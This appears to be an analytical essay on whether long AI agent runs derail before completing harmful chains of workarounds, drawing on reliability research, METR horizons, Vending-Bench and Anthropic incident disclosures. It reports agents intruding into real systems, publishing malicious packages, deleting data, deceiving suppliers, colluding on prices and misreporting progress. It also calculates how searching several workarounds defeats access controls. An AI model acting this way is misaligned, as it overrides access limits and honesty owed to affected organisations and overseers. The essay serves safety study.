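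The same critique accuses the paper of selective emphasis. The abstract mentions that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but according to the critique, consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments, and Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell in four of the five difficulty groups. The critique's author had already softened parts of the post after a comment by David Johnston, mostly about how the paper reports its results. A team member defended the emphasis because incoherence clearly rises with size or intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. But those two are the 2023 survey of opinions and the artificial valley, and the third, which tested real language models, had mixed results. The critique seems right on this point, and the team's blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent.

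### What the team changed

After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their abstract. They had written that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. They now write that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they have replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". The correction matters because a model that fails once in a thousand attempts may be dependable even if its failures are very inconsistent. A summary line in the revised paper still uses the older phrasing.

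The blog post changed more. Hägele and colleagues now describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future AI failures, where they first wrote "evidence", and they narrowed a heading that said scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" to a statement about errors. They also replaced a warning that incoherent AI isn't safe AI, because industrial accidents can cause serious harm, with a paragraph on the limits of the method. That is a pity, because the warning was the most direct answer to the derailment argument.

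### Two reasons to expect incoherence

The team offers two reasons for expecting such results, though it tested neither. The first is that language models are dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next by a rule. A language model adds a word, then works from the longer text. Only some dynamical systems keep moving towards a goal. Hägele and colleagues write that those which optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, such systems exist, but the chance of picking one at random is zero.

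The critique responds with a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers train systems towards what they want rather than picking them at random. A team member accepted all of this and said the point was that almost any useful property takes hard work to instil.

The dispute is then about whether anyone is working to make AI systems more coherent. According to the critique, AI companies are spending heavily on systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. The team member replied that companies reduce total error but make no real effort to change how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. This is a good defence of the paper, which is about what the remaining failures look like. It doesn't help the derailment argument, which depends on long runs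 failing often. Reducing total error makes that less likely, however the remaining error divides.

The team's other reason, that uncorrected variation builds up, applies directly to long runs. But these experiments don't establish how fast it builds up or how well agents correct it.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on models from 2026, but several researchers have measured how consistently newer agents fail. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) is the closest comparison. It ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench problems. For almost every problem, either all five runs succeeded or none did. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run and had a 44% success rate. On 19 problems, all five of its fixes failed, and they resembled one another far more than fixes for different problems did. GPT-5 had apparently misread each problem the same way in all five runs.

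Those 19 problems account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. If each run is scored as a success or a failure, all the error on them is bias, so GPT-5's error-incoherence can't be much above 0.32. The limit is about 0.20 for Llama 4, 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because there were only five runs per problem, and they aren't directly comparable with those of Hägele and colleagues, who scored individual unit tests. Still, GPT-5's failures here appear mostly consistent.

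However, runs tended to be shorter on problems where a model failed in this uniform way. The correlation was modest, at −0.26, but it fits the finding that longer attempts have less consistent errors.

A companion study, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), covers 8,000 runs on questions that require an agent to combine facts from several articles. Questions that took more steps produced more varied sequences of actions, partly because each extra step is another chance to differ. But 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were consistent, compared with 25% for the older Llama 3.1. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta argues that an early wrong action commits the agent to a mistaken course, and that voting can't help if most runs make the same early mistake. Some of these "errors" were only differences in wording, such as "Pasek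 and Paul" where the answer key had an ampersand.

Similar results exist for questions that need no long reasoning. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at cases where trained models had confidently named something false, and asked them again ten times. In 68.4% of these cases, the model repeated the same false answer. Some repetition was to be expected because the study selected confident errors.

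It is less clear whether agents take the same steps each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents mostly choose the same tools in the same order but vary the details they enter, and that this variation was not significantly related to success. A reliability tracker at Princeton reports that agents choose similar kinds of action but vary the order, and that even agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. The results may differ because of the tasks.

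### Ten steady runs

Suppose a software problem has ten unit tests. In each of ten runs, an agent misreads the problem in a different way at the start, works steadily from that misreading, and submits code that fails one test, a different one each time. Each test passes in nine of the ten runs, so the error is 0.10, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.09/0.10, or 0.90, even though the agent kept to its initial misreading throughout each run.

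Now suppose that in all ten runs the agent wanders until it hits the message limit. Hägele and colleagues scored a run that reached the limit as if the agent had changed nothing. All ten runs would therefore get identical marks, and error-incoherence would be 0, which means perfect consistency, even though the agent derailed every time.

Real results will lie between these extremes. If some runs wander off task and others succeed, this adds variance, so the rise with length may well include some derailment. But agents that take different paths early and then work steadily would produce a rise too, and Mehta's account of early mistakes suggests that such early splits are common. Distinguishing derailment from early splits would require looking inside the runs to check whether an agent is still pursuing at the end what it was pursuing after ten minutes.

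The measure also covers only what its target specifies. In the office example, an examiner who checked only whether the directors had an accurate report by nine would record no error, so the borrowed login and the self-approval would count as neither bias nor variance.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model departs from the objective it was trained on and how far that objective departs from what its developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tests, because correct answers and unit tests are clear targets. Where developers specify the objective badly, they worry that the second part would dominate as greater capability drives both variance and the first part towards zero. An agent trained to finish the report whatever stands in its way would have this problem. In ten runs, it might find ten different routes to the directors' inboxes, and all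 ten might involve using somebody else's account.

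## How errors add up over a long task

Premise 2 of the derailment argument, that longer runs are likelier to go off course, has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and it can never repair a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is then

p × p × … × p = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004%.

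By the same formula, a small improvement in per-step accuracy lets an agent complete much longer tasks. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general rule that an agent with per-step accuracy p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. This number rises steeply as p approaches 1.

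The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this reasoning against language models in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In his version the steps are tokens, and each new token is another chance to make a mistake the model can't recover from. Later models are evidence against this argument. GLM-5.3 typically wrote about 53,000 tokens on a puzzle in the *HyperLogic* benchmark. If one token in 10,000 were a fatal mistake, reasoning that long would end correctly about once in 200 attempts. Reasoning models do far better than that at such lengths because they can notice mistakes and correct them.

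### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the chance of success is the same at every step. It also assumes that an agent that makes an error can neither correct it nor reach the goal another way.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of success stays the same from turn to turn. They gave models five-letter words one at a time, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of a perfect record within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The models' own mistakes were part of the cause, since they made more errors later when the researchers planted wrong answers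 in the history. Qwen3 models that could reason before answering did not have this problem, so it isn't a fixed property of language models.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with the results of ten models on tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model completed 22%. The paper suggests that errors are correlated because an agent that makes an error tends to persist in it. But that can't explain the gap if every error is fatal, since the first error has already ended the run. Something must make the individual steps harder in longer tasks. Consistent with this, the paper also found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

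The average success rate of all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas the formula predicts a fall to 34%. However, the formula would look somewhat too pessimistic for any average of strong and weak models.

### How METR measures long tasks

Steps in ordinary work are hard to count, since logging in could be one step or four. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

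To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files was most likely to contain a password. Others took eight hours or more. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

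chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. METR's task suite has since grown to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the human time is an expert's estimate for 29% of them.

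METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task that takes a person eight hours may therefore take an agent much less time.

An agent can also fail a task without derailing. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 runs and gave up too early in 8, while o1 repeated failed actions in 2 and gave up too early in 16. Nearly all the other failures came from bad plans or faulty reasoning, which an agent can follow steadily to a wrong answer. So at most about 60% of these failures were derailments, and probably fewer, because "giving up early" included handing in work without checking it.

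METR also looks for runs in which an agent gamed the scoring, and its reviewers may change the score. An agent that reached its target by a forbidden route can therefore count as a failure, although someone worried about workarounds would count it as a success.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is

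S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. This is p^n again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. The horizon becomes a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also drew constant-hazard curves over METR's results for six agents. These curves have one adjustable number per agent, while METR's have two, and they fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison.

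Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. If that were right, the derailment argument would be much stronger, because an agent would complete a task ten half-lives long only about once in a thousand attempts.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but the real figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also noted that the human data mix people of different abilities, which would produce a similar pattern.

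### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's original model, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimate was below 1 for every model, and ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Ord put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

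The value of k makes a large difference on long tasks. If an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour is given an eight-hour task, its chance of success at constant hazard (k = 1) halves eight times, to 0.4%. With k = 0.6, it halves only 8^0.6, or about 3.5, times, to 9%. With k = 0.37, it halves about 2.2 times, to 22%.

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of one hour | 6-minute task | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
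|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 0.4% | about 1 in a trillion |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 74% | 22% | 7% |
| METR's logistic, β = 1 | 91% | 11% | 2.4% |

The last row uses β = 1 because that makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and METR's logistic curve give nearly the same prediction at eight hours. They also fit the data about equally well, though according to Ord the logistic fits slightly better. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) tested several curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull did about as well as the usual logistic, and a logistic with the same steepness for every model did best.

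The curves differ widely at the extremes. In the table, the logistic gives more than ten times the Weibull's chance of completing a 40-hour task, and Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. For long tasks, the suite has nothing over 30 hours, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates of how often an agent completes tasks far beyond its usual range therefore depend more on the choice of curve than on measurement.

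### Different tasks or different moments

METR's data compare short tasks with long ones. They don't record how likely an agent was to fail in the first hour of a task and in the fifth, so k = 0.6 doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate would be 45% on one-hour tasks, 36% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. Doubling the length from one hour to two removes only about a fifth of the successes, whereas a constant hazard for the whole collection would remove more than half. The hazard seems to fall because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half.

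Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with k below 1. A hazard that rises during each task can also produce the same curve, if tasks differ enough in difficulty. In Zhao's model, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that k within tasks is at least 0.6.

In METR's results, success rates differ a great deal between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task, six runs of the same task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs on a task agreed completely, compared with the roughly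 60% expected if the runs were independent.

This is a problem for the derailment argument. GPT-5 never broke down on a third of the tasks near its horizon, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that every run has an even chance of breaking down. If a chain of workarounds resembles those tasks, the average success rate is a poor guide to whether the chain will break. Other chains will resemble the tasks on which GPT-5 always failed, and running the agent again won't help much with those.

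The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then starts rising again. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and finds that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

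Zhao tried to use the agreement between repeated runs to infer what happens within tasks. No estimate gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, and estimates for several of the stronger models pointed to a rising one. But these estimates assume that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, and it did not hold. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers the models had to read. GLM-4.5 Air's early failures on long tasks may have a similar cause.

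The arithmetic runs also provide direct evidence about failure within a run. If the failure rate were steady, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that prediction. This supports premise 2 and is better evidence than anything in METR's curves. However, the models were small and had no tools, so they couldn't check their work against outside results. When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B at step 25 with the correct value, its error rate returned to roughly the level of a short task.

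### When agents can repair mistakes

Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs in time. The chance of completing n steps becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and repairs none of them, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes them 90% of the time. An agent that makes more errors can still do better if it repairs enough of them. With e at 5% and 99 errors in 100 repaired, it completes the 100 steps 95% of the time.

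Repairs of this kind lengthen the half-life, but the chance of success still falls exponentially as the task gets longer. The result changes more if an error sets the agent back without ending the run. Suppose an agent moves forward one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips back one. Its chance of taking 100 forward steps in a row is about one in 38,000. But it gains 0.8 of a step per action on average, so if nobody stops it, it will almost certainly reach step 100, typically after about 125 actions. A longer task then takes more time and money, but the agent can still be expected to finish it.

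It is much less clear how often real agents recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the underlying error.

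They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

This is good evidence that agents can miss obvious signs of trouble. It can't show how often they recover, because the sample contains only failures. If an agent had noticed the wrong name and found the real Alex Turner, its run would probably have succeeded and never entered the sample.

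### A fixed sequence or a search

The formula p^n fits a chain of workarounds only if each obstacle has one way past it and the agent gets one try. In the office example, the agent needed the northern region's figures, and the password in the old setup file was one way to get them. It might also have found a backup copy, an attachment in an old email or a folder that someone had shared too widely.

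Suppose an agent must get past three obstacles, and each workaround it tries has a 30% chance of succeeding. With one workaround for each obstacle, the agent gets past all three about 3% of the time. With five independent workarounds for each, it gets past any given obstacle 83% of the time and all three 58% of the time. The agent is then more likely than not to get through, even though most of its attempts fail and a log of the run would look disorganized.

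Agents search this way at least sometimes. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Gemma 4 12B could not sign a payment in someone else's name, so it later tried the exception procedure, which worked.

The calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the run, perhaps because it locks an account or alerts a colleague, the agent gets past all three obstacles 39% of the time. If that chance is 50%, the agent succeeds about 10% of the time. Errors therefore protect us much more when somebody or something reacts to them, and an organisation that ignores failed logins loses most of that protection.

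Having five workarounds also helps an agent less if they tend to fail together. One good access rule might block them all, or the agent might misunderstand the system in a way that makes every attempt fail. The tasks on which GPT-5 always failed suggest that such shared failures are common.

Some chains are close to fixed sequences. An agent might have to enter a one-time code before it expires, or change several records while keeping them consistent. For these, p^n may be roughly right, but n counts only the steps that must work the first time. A run of 500 actions might contain three such steps, and an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time would get all three right 73% of the time.

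## What going off course does to a chain

If only a few steps in a run have to work the first time, an agent can make many mistakes without breaking its chain of workarounds. Premise 3 of the derailment argument is that going off course ends the chain or scatters it. Whether that is true depends on what the agent does after a mistake. The agent in the office example could do any of these:

- It halts or loops. For instance, it mistypes the colleague's password and keeps trying the same wrong one until morning.
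- It wanders off to something harmless, such as choosing a new typeface for the report.
- It notices the mistake, repairs it and goes back to the job.
- It carries on without noticing. It might wrongly believe that the finance director has already approved the report, or the £200 spending limit might have dropped out of its notes.

When an agent goes off course, it may halt, loop or wander harmlessly, and these outcomes support the derailment argument. But the agent may also correct its mistake and resume the chain. Or it may lose track of a spending limit, which makes it more likely to buy the £600 data set. An error should therefore count in the formula p^n only if it stops the chain.

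It also helps to ask what an agent lost first: its goal, its constraints or its competence.

### A vending machine and the FBI

The best-known evidence of agents going off course comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to manage. An agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock from suppliers by email, set prices, and told a second agent when to refill the machine. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages. Each model had five runs. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes.

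Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average net worth of $2,218. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run sold nothing, and every model had runs that went off course.

The trouble usually began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the delivery date its supplier had given. Orders often came later in the day, so the attempt to refill the machine failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee continued, tried to report it to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to do anything more. In another run, it blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new one. The worst run by o3-mini ended with about 1,300 messages in which the model typed out the names of its tools instead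 of using them.

These runs are good evidence for premises 2 and 3. The agents first became less competent, misreading a delivery date, and then lost track of their goal. A chain of workarounds would not have got far in any of these runs.

Claude 3.5 Haiku responded differently to the same kind of mistake. It had checked its stock only once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, cut its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50. Haiku persisted despite being badly wrong. It did no damage because it had access to little more than a simulated email account.

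Halting was not always permanent. Early in one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed. Later it begged for something to do and offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. The software kept prompting it to continue, and more than 800 messages after giving up, it worked out from the date on an old email that its products had arrived, and made some sales. Anyone who checked halfway through would have concluded that the run was over.

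Full memories don't explain the agents' breakdowns well. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, and across nine models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse.

### Where the shopkeepers stand now

Those results are from February 2025. The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It is also harder, since suppliers may cheat or go out of business and customers may demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement isn't all due to the models. This hardly matters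 for the derailment argument, because anyone who deploys an agent can give it similar tools.

Staying on course did not make the agents honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments under a written policy. Grok's policy is the most relevant to premise 2, because an agent that writes down a bad habit as a rule can keep following it long after the original occasion is no longer in its memory.

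Agents competing on the same street sometimes agree to fix prices, but they don't keep these agreements very reliably. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

Not every new model does well. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It suspected all year that it was in a test. It treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion was correct, so the problem was excessive caution more than a loss of direction.

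The newest version uses real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Astra did best, losing an average of $89 and making no sales. Same Day Funeral Programs, one of the businesses on the results page of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, made two sales and lost $503. These losses are weak evidence of derailment, because a business can lose money in its first three days without having gone off course.

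### Drifting towards the means

An agent can also keep working competently while its goal changes. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal, then either exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue a different goal as a means to the first. They measured drift by how far an agent's later choices departed from a neutral baseline. All the agents tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure, though some models held to their goals much better than others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that reused the code, is subtitled "Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals".

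Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more likely to copy earlier patterns of behaviour as their context (the text a model has in front of it) gets longer. This could break a chain of workarounds or extend it, depending on what the agent has been doing. If the office agent has spent four hours reformatting tables, it may go on reformatting tables. If it has spent four hours getting logins and approvals, its context is full of examples of getting access, and it may keep seeking more after the report no longer requires it. Nobody seems to have tested the second case directly, but it follows naturally from the experiment in which a means to a goal competes with the goal.

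### Forgetting the rule before the task

An agent can lose its constraints sooner than its goals. Its history eventually becomes too long for the model to read, so the software around the model replaces older messages with a short summary, a step called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether rules survive compaction. Each of the 1,323 test sessions, run across seven models, began with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that would break the rule.

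No model broke a rule when it could see the whole history. After the history was compacted once into a summary, the models broke a rule in 30% of episodes, and the worst two did so in 59%. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it left the rule out. Summaries keep what helps the agent finish its current task, so an old rule about purchases can drop out.

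Violations of company policies, such as spending limits and approved regions, rose from 0% to 50%. The rise was only 6 percentage points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. That smaller rise is reassuring about the most alarming single steps, but the steps in the office example look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the company's rules.

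Chen's sessions were short, the summaries were deliberately tight, and the final request explicitly called for the forbidden action. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent on a real job would think of breaking a forgotten rule by itself. Putting the rule back after each compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%. A rule in the system message, the standing instructions that many programs do not compact, did not weaken at all. A spending policy that an agent reads in a company document halfway through the night has no such protection.

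Models may also stop following rules that are still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on eight rules during a long debugging session. Three rules required something, such as quoting an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, yet it quoted the incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed results broke prohibitions more often than requirements. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

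One plausible reason is that following a requirement leaves visible traces. A model that has quoted the incident number 15 times can copy its own example, but 15 replies without bullet points don't show that it was following a rule. If so, copying earlier behaviour would do more to keep a model following "always record purchases" than "never use a colleague's login".

Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. The final request was for a detailed incident report, a kind of document that often has bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that it is untested whether prohibitions on real misconduct fade at the same rate. Chen found a smaller effect for serious safety rules, which gives some reason to expect that they don't.

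The same problem appears in robotics. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) is about agents that steer a robot arm around an obstacle over hundreds of steps. By the time the arm nears the obstacle, the warning about it is tens of thousands of tokens back, and using a stronger model does not remove the problem. The paper proposes storing the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checking each route before the arm moves.

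An agent becomes more dangerous as it drifts if it forgets its prohibitions before it forgets its task. This is the worst case for premise 3. The office agent sees its main task again every time it updates its notes, because "send the report by nine" is still unfinished. Nothing similar prompts it to repeat the rule against using borrowed logins.

### Four intrusions during security tests

The clearest real examples of errors that didn't derail a model come from Anthropic's tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and judged all four more harshly.

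The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because someone had misconfigured the test. The four cases involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Each agent worked alone, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

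Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository to reach its target. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model's practice machine shut down on schedule, and the model searched for it and broke into a stranger's system nearby. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an unrelated organisation's machine.

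All these models had made a serious mistake about where they were or what they were allowed to do, yet they remained competent, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise. None of the instructions had stated which systems were off limits, so the models had not forgotten a constraint. They could have worked out that strangers' computers were not part of the exercise, but they kept reasoning their way to the more convenient answer.

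Anthropic measured this by taking the responses Mythos 5 had received from outside systems and showing them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise. A confused agent might have stopped at evidence like that, but Mythos 5 kept going because it had an explanation for it.

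Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. All four of its runs picked the same wrong company. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, this is a consistent error, so averaging over more runs would not have removed it.

### When earlier steps keep a run going

Early mistakes can lead a model to make more mistakes, as they did in the running-total experiment described earlier. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and found that making models larger did not fix it. In arithmetic, self-conditioning ruins the result, so it supports premise 2.

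In the Anthropic runs, something similar kept the intrusions going. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well the reminder worked depended on how recently the model had seen it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
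| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity undid more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two cases it studied closely.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that it might be doing harm. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions could affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they could in up to 88% of its answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero after the first compaction, then jumped to about 40% after the second. So the summary made during compaction can remove a mistaken certainty as well as a rule, though nobody should rely on that.

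A long history made up of steps in a chain of workarounds can keep an agent on that chain. This is a problem for the derailment argument, which assumes that a long history pulls the agent away from the chain.

### How long the chains were

Premise 1 is that serious harm needs a long chain of workarounds. Anthropic charted three of the runs action by action:

| Model | Actions in the run | Chose an outside target | Got in |
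|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,881 | 60–69 | by 1,450 |
| Research model | 1,329 | about 740 | from 772 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,074 | about 1,816 | by 1,841 |

The runs were long, but in two of the three intrusions the long part came before the chain, and the chain itself was short. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target without success, then needed about 25 to start downloading a real company's user data. The research model needed about 30 to begin breaking in.

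Mythos 5 did chain about four workarounds, each of which made the next possible. It found login details that got it onto the internet, obtained an email address that the repository would accept, published the package, and used what leaked back. Most of the 1,300 or so actions between its decision and the upload were part of failed attempts to register an account, including a search for a phone number and for money to pay for one. Very few actions succeeded, but the agent needed only one way to register that worked, so the process looks much more like a search than a fixed sequence.

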